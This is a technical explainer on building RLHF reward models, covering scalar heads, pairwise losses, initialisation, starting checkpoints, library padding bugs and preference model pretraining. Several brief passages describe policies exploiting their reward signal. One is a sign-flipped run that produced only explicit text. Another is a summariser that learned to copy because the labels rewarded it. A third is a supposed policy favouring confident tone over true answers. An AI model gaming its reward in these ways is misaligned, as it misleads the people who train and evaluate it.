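loss = −log [e^*r*_b / (e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂ + e^*r*₃ + e^*r*₄)]

If the four scores are 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, their exponentials are 2.72, 1.65, 1 and 0.61. The model therefore gives the first response a probability of 45.5%, and if the person picks it, the loss is 0.79. With four equal scores, the probability would be 25% and the loss 1.39. GPT-1 had handled multiple-choice questions the same way, scoring each candidate separately and applying a softmax to the scores. Using four candidates also saves reading time, since a person can read the prompt once and judge four responses.

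The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, so minimising it as printed would lower the score of the chosen response. A code change introduced a different sign error, which reversed both the reward and the KL penalty. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but with the KL penalty also reversed, training pushed the policy towards the lowest scores while keeping its English natural. Human labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the run had finished.

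Rescaling multiplies every score by a gain and adds an offset. If the trained scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, a gain of 0.5 and an offset of −1.5 give them a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The order of the responses stays the same, but a difference of 1.0 shrinks to 0.5 and the corresponding Bradley–Terry prediction drops from 73.1% to 62.2%, so the scores no longer reflect the confidence learned in training. However, rescaling keeps the scores on a constant scale each time the reward model is retrained, so a KL penalty of a given strength has roughly the same effect throughout a run.

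### A fresh head at every retraining

The Pong result had shown the danger of collecting all comparisons at the start. As a policy learns, its writing changes, and the reward model has to score text unlike any it was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues therefore also tried collecting comparisons throughout the run, on responses from the current policy. They trained the reward model once before the policy started learning and 19 more times along the way.

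OpenAI trained each new reward model from the original language model, with a new random head and a single pass through all the comparisons collected so far, instead of continuing to train the previous reward model. Its announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), explains that human data is expensive and will always be scarce, so starting again from GPT-2 is easy. A run uses 20 reward models in turn, which start with the same body but different random heads. Mistakes in one model can affect the next only through the comparisons.

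### Results with 5,000 and 60,000 comparisons

On the two style tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a policy whose continuations people preferred to GPT-2's 88% of the time for positive tone and 86% of the time for description. In batches of eight, 5,000 comparisons give only about 625 updates of the reward model's weights. Using 20,000 comparisons made hardly any difference. The policy trained with 5,000 won 48% and 47% of the time against the one trained with 20,000. Collecting comparisons during the run made no clear difference either.

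Ziegler and colleagues suggested that this might be related to how little data the style tasks need, and cited earlier OpenAI work in which a language model learned to recognise sentiment from very few labelled examples. If so, the hidden states already separated happy text from unhappy text, and the new head mainly had to learn from the comparisons which direction to reward.

The labels were noisy. When two of the hired labellers judged the same four positive continuations, they picked the same one 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Two of the researchers agreed 62% of the time.

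Summarisation took 60,000 comparisons. People preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written references 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. But simply copying the first three sentences of the source beat the policy 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news. The policy had also learned to copy, and 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% in its news summaries came straight from the source.

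A sentence copied from an article usually remains true. The researchers checked 30 news summaries and found 29 accurate, compared with 19 from a model fine-tuned on reference summaries and 6 from plain GPT-2. They had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and suspected that some labellers saved time by choosing whatever had been copied. The researchers themselves thought the reference summaries were better, so although the reward model had fitted the labels well, the labels did not measure the quality they wanted.

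The policy copied selectively. It reproduced the first three words of a Reddit post 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "so". Ziegler and colleagues did not credit the reward model with recognising empty introductions, because plain GPT-2 also skipped those openings. The policy started as a copy of GPT-2, so it could have had this habit before reinforcement learning began. A behaviour seen after reinforcement learning can come from the policy's pretraining, the reward model's pretraining or the human labels, and examining the finished policy alone is not enough to tell which.

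### Why one body could not do both jobs

The reward model and the policy start from the same weights, so Ziegler and colleagues tried to combine them in one network with two heads, an unembedding to generate text and a scalar head to score it. They hoped this would save computation, and that learning to generate text would improve the scoring. They also hoped the reward model would improve along with the policy and be harder to exploit. Despite several attempts, they couldn't get it to work.

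Training one network to both score and write was difficult because the two tasks had very different amounts of data. The reward model had at most 60,000 human choices to train on, while the policy trained on 2 million of its own responses. If the network sees each human choice once, scoring accounts for less than 3% of its training examples, and the shared body adapts mostly to writing. Repeating the human choices restores the balance, but the network then memorises them. GPT-1 had trained one body on two losses without this problem because both were computed on the same texts.

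In this kind of reinforcement learning, a value function estimates partway through a response what score the finished response will get. Ziegler and colleagues had attached it to the policy as an extra head. In OpenAI's next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave it a separate network, because updates to the value function could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. They initialised this network from the reward model, which was already trained to score complete summaries, and trained it to predict those scores from incomplete ones.

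### The recipe of 2020

Stiennon and colleagues concentrated on Reddit summaries and used larger models in the style of GPT-3, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each pretrained model on about 117,000 Reddit posts to imitate the summaries that users had written for their own posts. Then they added a randomly initialised linear head to this supervised model and trained it on human comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues had started their main reward models for summarisation directly from the pretrained GPT-2.

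| | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model for summarisation | Pretrained GPT-2 | Supervised summarisation model |
| Human judgment | Best of four | Better of two |
| Loss | Softmax over four scores | Bradley–Terry |
| Scale of scores | Mean 0, variance 1 on the language model's responses | Mean 0 on human-written summaries |
| Passes through the data | One | One |
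| Collection of labels | Mostly during policy training | In large batches between training runs |

The new zero point makes scores easier to interpret. If a summary scores 1.0, the reward model gives it a 73% chance of being preferred to a typical human-written summary, which scores 0. Stiennon and colleagues describe only shifting the mean, not changing the scale, so differences between scores can be read the same way as in training.

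They also took far more care over the labels, writing detailed instructions, answering questions in a shared chat room and dismissing labellers who did poorly. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). People preferred the summaries of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The labels improved, the models grew and the starting point changed all at once, so the improvement over the 2019 summaries can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

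Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model with between 3 and 10 random seeds and kept the one that did best on held-out comparisons, counting only those where the labeller was confident. They used several seeds because they found that both the order of the data and the head's random initial weights affected the results. They cited Dodge and colleagues, who had measured the same two effects in BERT. They also tried at least seven learning rates. Because each published reward model was the best of several runs, a single run of the same recipe would on average do somewhat worse.

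The token at which the score is read also matters. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the procedure with openly available models and printed a reward model's output at every token of one summary. The output was −4.87 at the first token and stayed negative almost to the end, then reached 0.65 at the end-of-text marker. They saw the same pattern in all their models. The loss used only the score at that marker, so the head was never trained to produce sensible scores at other tokens.

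### What an untrained head scores

Stiennon and colleagues write that they drew the head's initial weights from N(0, 1/(*d* + 1)), a normal distribution with mean 0. The second number in this notation is usually the variance. The code sets the standard deviation to 1/√(*d* + 1), which gives a variance of 1/(*d* + 1), so the formula and the code agree. Hugging Face and Huang and colleagues both call the formula a typo because the code uses the square root.

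The choice keeps the initial scores at a moderate size whatever the width of the network. Take the model with 6.7 billion parameters, whose hidden state has *d* = 4,096 numbers, and assume that each of them has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and is independent of the others. The score is a sum of 4,096 products of a weight and one of these numbers. Each product has a variance of 1 × 1/4,097, and the variances add up:

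variance of the score = 4,096 × 1/4,097 ≈ 0.9998

The standard deviation of the scores is therefore about 1. If the standard deviation of the weights had been 1/(*d* + 1), the scores would have varied by only about 0.016, and the reward model would initially have given all responses nearly equal scores.

The untrained reward model's scores come from random weights, so it prefers the better of two responses only half the time. Its predictions are also overconfident. If each score has a standard deviation of 1 and the hidden states of the two responses are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. A difference of that size corresponds to an 80% predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is better. Averaged over all such differences, the Bradley–Terry loss is about 0.90, compared with 0.69 for a head that gives every response the same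 score. Early training therefore has to undo some arbitrary preferences as well as learn the right ones.

The components of real hidden states are correlated, and two summaries of the same post are likely to have similar states, which would make the initial differences smaller. The calculation also covers only the average over many random heads. A particular head could by chance start out pointing in a useful direction, which is one reason to try several seeds.

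Starting weights matter more for a value function than for a reward model, because the policy learns from the value function's estimates from the start. Developers finish training a reward model before using its scores to train the policy, so random starting weights do less harm. The 2019 code sets all the value head's weights to zero at the start. In 2026, Roitman still recommends zeros or small random weights for value heads, because wildly wrong first estimates can make the policy's updates unstable.

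### What the papers took from text classification

These reward models clearly resemble the classifiers of 2018, but the papers' reference lists show less borrowing than the resemblance suggests.

| Earlier work | Böhm and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Absent | Source for learning from human choices | Related work |
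| Dai and Le | Absent | Background | Precedent for pretraining |
| ULMFiT | Absent | Background | Absent |
| GPT-1 | Absent | Source for the linear head | Precedent for pretraining |
| BERT | Used as encoder | Absent | Absent |

The connection between GPT-1 and the scalar head is the best documented. Ziegler and colleagues cite the GPT-1 paper in the sentence that introduces the head, and Radford worked on both papers. Stiennon and colleagues cite no source where they introduce their own head, but they describe their method as similar to the one in Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 paper, and Radford was again a coauthor. For the size of the initial weights, they cite a 2010 paper by Glorot and Bengio on training deep networks.

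Böhm and colleagues used BERT as a frozen encoder. Both OpenAI papers cite their work but adopt neither the frozen body nor the large head. Ziegler and colleagues already had their own design, and they call the work of Böhm and colleagues concurrent. BERT's clearest contribution to the 2020 recipe is indirect. Stiennon and colleagues tried several seeds, and the study they cite to explain why consisted entirely of experiments on BERT.

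The reference lists don't tie the pairwise loss to GPT-1's multiple-choice tests either. Böhm and colleagues used it without citing Christiano and colleagues, GPT-1 or even Bradley and Terry. Stiennon and colleagues trace their approach to reward modelling back to learning to rank, a branch of research on search engines. A search engine has to order documents for a query, so researchers trained programs to score each document, using people's relevance judgments or records of which results they clicked. A reward model does nearly the same job, with the prompt as the query and the responses as the documents. The work they cite goes back to 1989.

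ULMFiT's training sequence is the closest match, with three stages that run in the same order as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling. But Stiennon and colleagues don't cite ULMFiT, and Ziegler and colleagues cite it only as evidence that one pretrained model can do well on many datasets. They use neither gradual unfreezing nor a separate learning rate for each layer.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues first trained a supervised summarisation model because they needed it to write summaries for people to compare and to serve as the starting point for the policy. They could then use the same model for the reward model without extra supervised training. OpenAI's summary of the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, lists training this initial model as the first of four steps, before collecting any comparisons.

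The 2019 paper contains a closer parallel to ULMFiT's second stage. For the two style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 further as a language model on a collection of books, without labels, before adding the reward head. Howard and Ruder had recommended the same step for classifiers, although Ziegler and colleagues do not credit them for it. Ziegler and colleagues also had a practical reason for this step, because the policy had to continue excerpts from those same books.

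## How later laboratories and software libraries build reward models

Later reward models have largely kept the scalar head and pairwise loss used in 2020. They differ mainly in the checkpoint (saved set of weights) from which training starts.

### InstructGPT: two accounts of the starting point

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example responses, then trained a reward model on people's rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts.

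In the main text, Ouyang and colleagues write that they started from the supervised model, removed the unembedding layer and trained the network to output a scalar, as in the 2020 recipe for summaries. But in the appendix, they write that the final reward model started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that they had fine-tuned on nine public language datasets, including MultiNLI, the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ and the reading-comprehension exams of RACE. They say this was "mostly for historical reasons" and that they "find similar results when initializing the RM from the GPT-3 or SFT models".

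All three checkpoints came from GPT-3, so the finding concerns the training between pretraining and reward modelling, not pretraining itself. Ouyang and colleagues give no figures for the comparison. Even if the reward models were equally accurate, they could still disagree often. In a separate test, their reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers whose data they were trained on. Two models with that accuracy would each get 27.6% of the pairs wrong, and if they never erred on the same pair, they would disagree on 55.2% of them.

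OpenAI also trained reward models with 175 billion parameters. These could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but their training was less stable, which made them worse starting points for the value function. Using a reward model and a value function of that size would also have greatly increased the compute needed for reinforcement learning. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward models trained stably at a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies. OpenAI therefore used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

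OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass because the same responses kept recurring. Putting all the pairs for a prompt into one batch solved the problem. It also saved computation, since the network processes each of the nine responses once instead of two responses for each of the 36 pairs.

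### Llama 2: a reward model that knows what the policy knows

Meta's researchers report in *Llama 2* (2023) that they started their reward models from checkpoints of the chat model and replaced the output layer with a "regression head" that produces one number. They wanted the reward model to have the same knowledge as the chat model, because a mismatch "could result in favoring hallucinations", or made-up statements.

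If the chat model has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia and the reward model has not, the reward model has no basis for scoring "Canberra" above "Sydney". It can still reward features that often go with good answers, such as a confident tone and detail, and reinforcement learning would push the policy towards those features whether or not the answer is true. A reward model that starts from the chat checkpoint has the fact in its weights, so training on comparisons can teach it to reward the correct answer.

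For this to work, the comparisons have to favour true answers often enough for the reward model to learn the pattern. Starting from the chat model also doesn't protect against shared errors, because if the chat checkpoint has "Sydney" stored as the answer, the reward model does too.

Meta reports no test of this argument. Its reward-model experiments vary the size of the model, the comparisons and the loss, but not the starting point. InstructGPT provides some indirect evidence against a strong version of the argument, since its 6-billion-parameter reward model surely held less knowledge than the 175-billion-parameter policy it was used to train. But OpenAI judged its reward models by the overall strength of the policies, and a policy can improve overall while making up more facts.

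Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety, both from chat checkpoints. The safety model picked the preferred response in 64.5% of Meta's safety comparisons and 56.2% of its helpfulness comparisons. The helpfulness model scored 62.8% and 63.2% on the same sets. Since both models started from the same kind of checkpoint, the seven-point difference on helpfulness came from the choice of training comparisons.

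Meta's labellers also recorded how much better the preferred response was, and the researchers used these ratings to set a margin *m* in the loss:

loss = −log σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected − *m*)

With a score difference of 1.0, a margin of 1.0 raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.693, so training pushes the two scores further apart. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

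### A classifier with one label

Transformers, Hugging Face's open-source library of language models, has a ready-made sequence-classification class for models such as BERT and GPT-2, so developers don't have to write a scalar head. TRL, Hugging Face's library for RLHF, loads a reward model as a sequence classifier with one label.

In the code that many of the library's decoders share, Hugging Face (2025) builds and runs the classifier as follows:

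1. Load the body of the model without its unembedding.
2. Add a new linear layer named "score", with one row of weights per label and no bias.
3. Apply this layer to the hidden state at every position.
4. Keep only the result at the last token that isn't padding.

The missing bias does not affect the Bradley–Terry loss. TRL offers an optional extra loss that sets the zero point by pulling the scores towards zero.

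The class still has a classifier's default of two labels, enough for "positive" and "negative". In *Training RewardTrainer*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user building a reward model from GPT-2 noticed that an example for TRL left this default in place, and asked whether the number should be one. Current versions of TRL set it to one automatically, according to Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*. When a classifier has only one label, Transformers treats the task as predicting a number and provides a squared-error loss, according to Hugging Face's GPT-2 documentation. TRL instead computes the Bradley–Terry loss from the scores of the two responses.

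The initial weights also differ from OpenAI's. OpenAI scaled them to the width of the hidden state, which keeps the standard deviation of the untrained scores at about 1. With its GPT-2 settings, Transformers draws every weight matrix with a standard deviation of 0.02, whatever the width. If the numbers in the hidden state are independent with a variance of 1, the untrained scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 × √*d*, where *d* is the width. That is 0.55 for the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768, and would be 1.28 at a width of 4,096.

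TRL leaves the choice of checkpoint to the user. Examples in its documentation start from two small Alibaba models, Qwen3-0.6B and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Its default training settings differ from those OpenAI used for InstructGPT. TRL makes three passes through the comparisons at a learning rate of 0.0001, while OpenAI made one pass at 0.000009 and found that further passes quickly led to overfitting. The best settings vary with the model and the data.

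### Finding the last token

A scalar head uses the hidden state at the end of the text, but for years part of the library could select the wrong position. The old code located the last token by counting the tokens that weren't padding and subtracting one, since positions are numbered from zero. This works when the padding comes after the text.

"The sky is blue" has four tokens. With three padding tokens in front, the text occupies positions 3 to 6. The old rule subtracts one from the number of text tokens, which gives 4 − 1 = 3, the position of "The". In a decoder, the hidden state at "The" doesn't depend on later tokens, so any sentence starting with that word would get the same score, and the program would show no error.

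The current code sets the position number of every padding token to zero and takes the largest number that remains, which is 6 in the example. *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models* introduced this rule. The change began with Google's Gemma models and spread to the library's other classifiers, but it missed one decoder, BioGPT. That model returned "silently wrong" outputs for texts with padding on the left until June 2026, when Sun corrected it in *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification*. The sample code in Lambert's course also counts tokens and subtracts one, so anyone who copies it must pad on the right.

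Some models, including GPT-2 by default, have no padding token, and Transformers raises an error when they are used to classify more than one text at a time. TRL avoids this by using the end-of-text token as padding. However, the classifier identifies padding by its token number, so it also skips the genuine end-of-text token and takes the score from the token before it. In a decoder, the hidden state at that earlier token is the same whether or not an end-of-text token follows, so the reward model gives a finished response the same score as one that broke off after the same word. In the reconstruction of OpenAI's recipe by Huang and colleagues, the head instead computes the score from the end-of-text token itself.

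### The recipe in 2026

Two papers apply the old recipe to newer models. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models that score how well advice fits a culture's customs. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (Haque, Islam and Karray, 2026) covers models with 70 to 410 million parameters, small enough to run on personal devices.

| Reward model | Starting checkpoint | New head | Score read at | Weights trained | Reason given for the checkpoint |
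|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 6-billion-parameter GPT-3, tuned on public datasets | Linear layer | Not stated | Whole network | "Historical reasons" |
| Llama 2 | Chat model | Regression head | Not stated | Whole network | Same knowledge as the policy |
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B | Linear layer with random weights | Last non-padding token | Whole network | None |
| Haque and colleagues | Supervised models | Linear layer | Not stated | Low-rank adapters and head | None |

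Low-rank adapters, known as LoRA, make fine-tuning cheaper. The pretrained weight matrix *W* stays fixed, and training adjusts two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose scaled product is added to it:

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

The rank *r* sets how thin the matrices are, and α scales the change. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, adapters of rank 16 have 2 × 16 × 1,000 = 32,000 trainable weights instead of a million.

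A random scalar head needs different treatment because it has no pretrained weights worth preserving. Haque and colleagues train all of its weights alongside the adapters. In TRL, users have to list the "score" layer among the parts to train. If they forget, the head keeps its random weights throughout training, although the adapters can still move the hidden states of good responses in whatever direction raises the head's score.

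Haque and colleagues built their pairs without human judgments, making the worse text in each by cutting a good one off mid-sentence, shuffling its sentences or replacing it with a text from another prompt. Yuan and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, grade responses from 1 to 5, then paired higher-graded responses with lower-graded ones. The Bradley–Terry loss works with preferences from any source, so the term "human feedback" fits the original method better than some of its current uses.

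Some larger reward models also still start from supervised checkpoints. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) reports a reward model that started from the supervised version of Llama-7B, a choice that follows Stiennon and colleagues.

Yuan and colleagues also trained an ordinary two-label classifier. It starts from Qwen3-8B, has a linear head at the last non-padding token, and predicts whether a response is grounded in the relevant cultural norm. During reinforcement learning, they add its probability for "grounded" to the reward model's score. The classifier and the reward model have nearly the same design, but only the classifier outputs a probability. They had to rescale the raw scores of two reward models before using them as rewards. The scores of their 4-billion-parameter reward model had a median of −2.1 on validation responses, and for another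 reward model based on Qwen3-4B, they used a median of 5.4.

### What open reward models start from

Yuan and colleagues compared their reward models with seven released by other developers. Three belong to Skywork Reward V2, the newest series in the comparison, and are based on Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Of the other four, all from 2024, ArmoRM and INF-ORM are based on Llama models, and QRM and an earlier Skywork model are based on Gemma 2. All seven use decoders from three families: Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

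In 2023, open reward models were built on more varied base models than they are now. *Llama 2* compares its own reward models with two of them. The Open Assistant project's model was built on DeBERTa, an encoder derived from BERT, and SteamSHP-XL was built on FLAN-T5, which has both an encoder and a decoder. Many reward models are now built on the same few decoders, so any trait that survives from a base model could appear in several of them.

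Two reward models built on the same base model can still perform differently. On CultureForest, a test of advice in cultural situations, Yuan and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of 16 responses. Their model based on Qwen3-0.6B scored 58.9, while the Skywork model of the same size and family scored 54.5. Choosing at random gave 56.9, so the general preferences the Skywork model had learned led it to choose worse advice than chance here. Training settings may account for part of the gap, but the comparisons used to train each model are the most likely cause.

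### Models that write out a judgment

A generative reward model keeps the unembedding and outputs its judgment as text. Meta tried a simple version in 2023 by prompting GPT-4 to choose the better of two answers, A and B. GPT-4 had no training for this particular task, but its choices matched those of Meta's labellers on 58.6% of the helpfulness comparisons. The Open Assistant model and SteamSHP-XL, both built to score responses, reached 53.8% and 52.8%. Meta's own helpfulness model reached 63.2%, but it had trained on comparisons from the same source.

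The advantage of keeping the unembedding is clear from the formula for such a verdict. Let *h* be the hidden state just before the model writes "A" or "B", and let *u*_A and *u*_B be the rows of the unembedding for those two tokens. If the program considers only these two tokens, then

P(A) = σ((*u*_A − *u*_B) · *h*)

The difference *u*_A − *u*_B takes the place of the scalar head's weight vector *w*. Because both rows come from pretraining, the model can give a useful verdict before it is trained on any comparisons. A scalar head reads a hidden state computed from one response, whereas the judge's hidden state is computed from both. The judge can therefore produce cyclic preferences, which are impossible with a single score per response, and its verdict can depend on which response comes first.

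Keeping the unembedding also lets the model write out its reasoning before the verdict, for example by checking a calculation or going through a list of criteria step by step. Developers can change the criteria by editing the prompt, whereas a scalar reward model would need new comparisons and further training. A written judgment is slower to produce than a scalar score, because it takes one run of the network for every token instead of a single run.

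Yuan and colleagues use both kinds of model. The scalar reward model learns from grades given by GPT-5.6 Sol, then scores the policy's responses during reinforcement learning. Each training run has 880 steps of 32 responses, for a total of 28,160 responses to score. To check the grades, two people rated 100 responses. The rank correlation between the human ratings and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 0.75, slightly higher than the 0.71 between the two people. The scalar head approximates a larger model's written judgments quickly and at low cost, but it can pick up that model's mistakes as well as those of its own base model.

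Written judgments can also serve directly as the reward. Yuan and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which graded each response for cultural fit, social fit and politeness. Training on these grades lowered a Qwen3-4B policy's score on CultureForest from 56.2 to 24.5, while training with their own scalar model raised it to 57.6. Training with the general-purpose Skywork model, which also outputs a scalar, lowered the score to 24.0, so the written format alone can't explain the failure. Neither Skywork nor the Llama judge had been trained on the cultural comparisons, and the Llama judge was also far smaller than the frontier models that developers use for grading.

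## Experiments that change the pretrained starting point

In its 2020 work on summaries, OpenAI varied the size of the starting model. Other researchers have since varied the stage of training, the pretraining run and the model family.

### Larger starting models

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, matching the gain from doubling the model would take about 1.6 doublings of the data, or three times as many comparisons. Over the full ranges tested, the same rates imply a gain of about 11 points from model size (6.3 doublings) and 3 points from data (three doublings).

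The researchers also tested two of their reward models on material unlike the training data: news summaries, and Reddit summaries that people had changed in known ways.

| Test | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a labeller about two news summaries | 62.4% | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| Prefers a summary after a labeller has improved it | 79.4% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
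| Prefers the original to a version with the people's roles reversed | 92.9% | 97.2% | Not given |

Reversing the roles leaves the length and most of the words unchanged, so the high scores on the last test show that both models used more than surface features. The 62.4% for news summaries may be an error, because an appendix table gives the smaller model 64.8% and lists 62.4% as the agreement between labellers and a rule based on length alone. If 64.8% is right, the smaller model beat the length rule by only 2.4 points, and the larger model beat it by 4.1.

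The larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, also did badly when a labeller's improvement made a summary shorter. It preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The appendix breaks the edits down for both models, with slightly different totals. The smaller model preferred 63.6% of the shortening edits and 86.8% of the lengthening ones, and the larger model preferred 66.0% and 89.2%. The gap is 23.2 points for both models, almost twice the 12.4 points for people. A fivefold increase in size made the model a little more accurate on both kinds of edit but did not reduce its bias towards length.

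The larger model did worse on some artificial summaries. It scored a post's title higher than the same title written twice 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model. But it did better when the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts that weren't asking for advice, scoring the correct summary higher 74.5% of the time, compared with 34.3% for the smaller model.

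A larger language model is not necessarily a better judge. Stiennon and colleagues ranked summaries by the probability that their supervised models assigned to them, with no reward training. On one set of summaries, these rankings agreed with labellers 54.5% of the time for the smaller model and 54.3% for the larger one. Reward models of the same two sizes agreed with labellers 67.5% and 69.7% of the time. The models needed training on human comparisons to turn what they had learned about text into judgments of quality.

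However, a larger network has more weights to fit to the comparisons and also learned more during pretraining, so this experiment can't show how much of the 1.8 points comes from each.

### Starting before or after supervised fine-tuning

OpenAI remarked that its pretrained and supervised checkpoints gave similar results, but published no numbers. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) report numbers for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. They trained reward models from Meta's pretrained model and from several chat models derived from it. They trained each for one pass through the same public set of comparisons, HelpSteer2-Preference, and searched for the best learning rate separately for each starting model. They then tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses.

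| Starting checkpoint | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama 3.1 | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Tülu 3, supervised stage | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Hermes 3 | 95.5 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |

Starting from the supervised model raised scores by 11.3 points on average, but by only 1.4 on ordinary chat. The gain was 20.2 on safety, where the data for supervised fine-tuning often include examples of refusing harmful requests. This variation may explain why OpenAI saw no difference. A reward model depends more on its starting weights when its training comparisons haven't covered a topic. OpenAI's researchers trained and tested on comparisons of the same kind, while much of RewardBench differs from HelpSteer2-Preference.

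The supervised checkpoint was trained on more text than the pretrained one and also learned the format of a conversation, so the experiment can't show whether the gain came from new knowledge or from learning the format.

After supervised fine-tuning, Tülu 3 was trained on preference comparisons and then with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Starting from the checkpoints produced by these two later stages lowered the RewardBench score by 3% to 5%. That loss looks less general in light of a second experiment. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from the same three Tülu checkpoints on two other collections of comparisons, with 270,000 and 80,000 pairs, and tested them on a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most with one right response and three wrong ones. The supervised checkpoint led by 0.7 to 1.5 points when they used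 either collection alone, but with both together it scored 68.2 and the two later checkpoints scored 68.7. They also found that every chat version of Llama 3.1 they tried was a better start than the pretrained model, which agrees with the larger effect in the table.

None of the experiments in this section include a reward model whose whole body started from random weights, so they don't measure the total contribution of pretraining to a modern reward model. The nearest evidence comes from classifiers such as GPT-1, which did much worse without pretraining.

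### Preference model pretraining

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tried adding a different stage, which teaches the network to judge answers. They worked at Anthropic with decoders of 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and called the stage preference model pretraining (PMP). It comes after language-model pretraining and before training on the comparisons of interest. Its data come from public websites, where readers have already judged millions of texts:

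- 5.8 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites
- 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, where the better one has more upvotes
- 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism

A Stack Exchange answer gets log₂(1 + upvotes) points, rounded to a whole number, plus one more if the asker accepted it. An accepted answer with seven upvotes gets 3 + 1 = 4 points, so it ranks above an unaccepted answer with one upvote, which gets 1.

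The obvious next step is to train on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Askell and colleagues got better results by first converting each ranking into good and bad labels. Suppose answer A beats answer B. The conversion writes a label in front of each answer and produces two new pairs:

- "GOOD" followed by A beats "BAD" followed by A
- "BAD" followed by B beats "GOOD" followed by B

In this version, the network has to learn whether a label fits the text that follows it. After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, reward models first trained on this version were on average 5 points more accurate across the tests than those first trained on the original rankings. After fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs, they were 2 points more accurate.

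Not all of the researchers had expected this, since a reward model's job is to rank. Their explanation is that training on rankings gives every text a place on a scale, and a new task may need a different order. Popularity on Stack Exchange, for instance, is a poor guide to which of two summaries is more faithful. Fine-tuning then has to undo the old order before it can teach the new one. Labels may cause less trouble because the converted pairs don't directly force A's scores above B's. Both texts in a pair contain the same answer, so adding a constant to both scores for A leaves the loss unchanged.

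To test the explanation, they invented 676 symbols, one for each ordered pair of capital letters, and ranked them at random. They pretrained reward models on versions of this ranking with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random pairs of symbols swapped, then fine-tuned all of them on the original ranking. The more swaps in the pretraining ranking, the more comparisons the model needed to learn the original. Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, it learned more slowly than a model with no such pretraining. A model pretrained only on which symbols were in the top half did about as well as one pretrained on a moderately scrambled ranking. Coarse labels are thus a compromise, since a ranking close to the final one would prepare the model better but developers seldom have one.

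After fine-tuning on labelled comparisons, models with preference model pretraining (PMP) did better on average across tests of summaries, everyday reasoning and ethical judgments. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, PMP significantly improved models above about a billion parameters, while smaller ones didn't appear to benefit. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. PMP is therefore most useful to a developer with a large model and few comparisons for fine-tuning.

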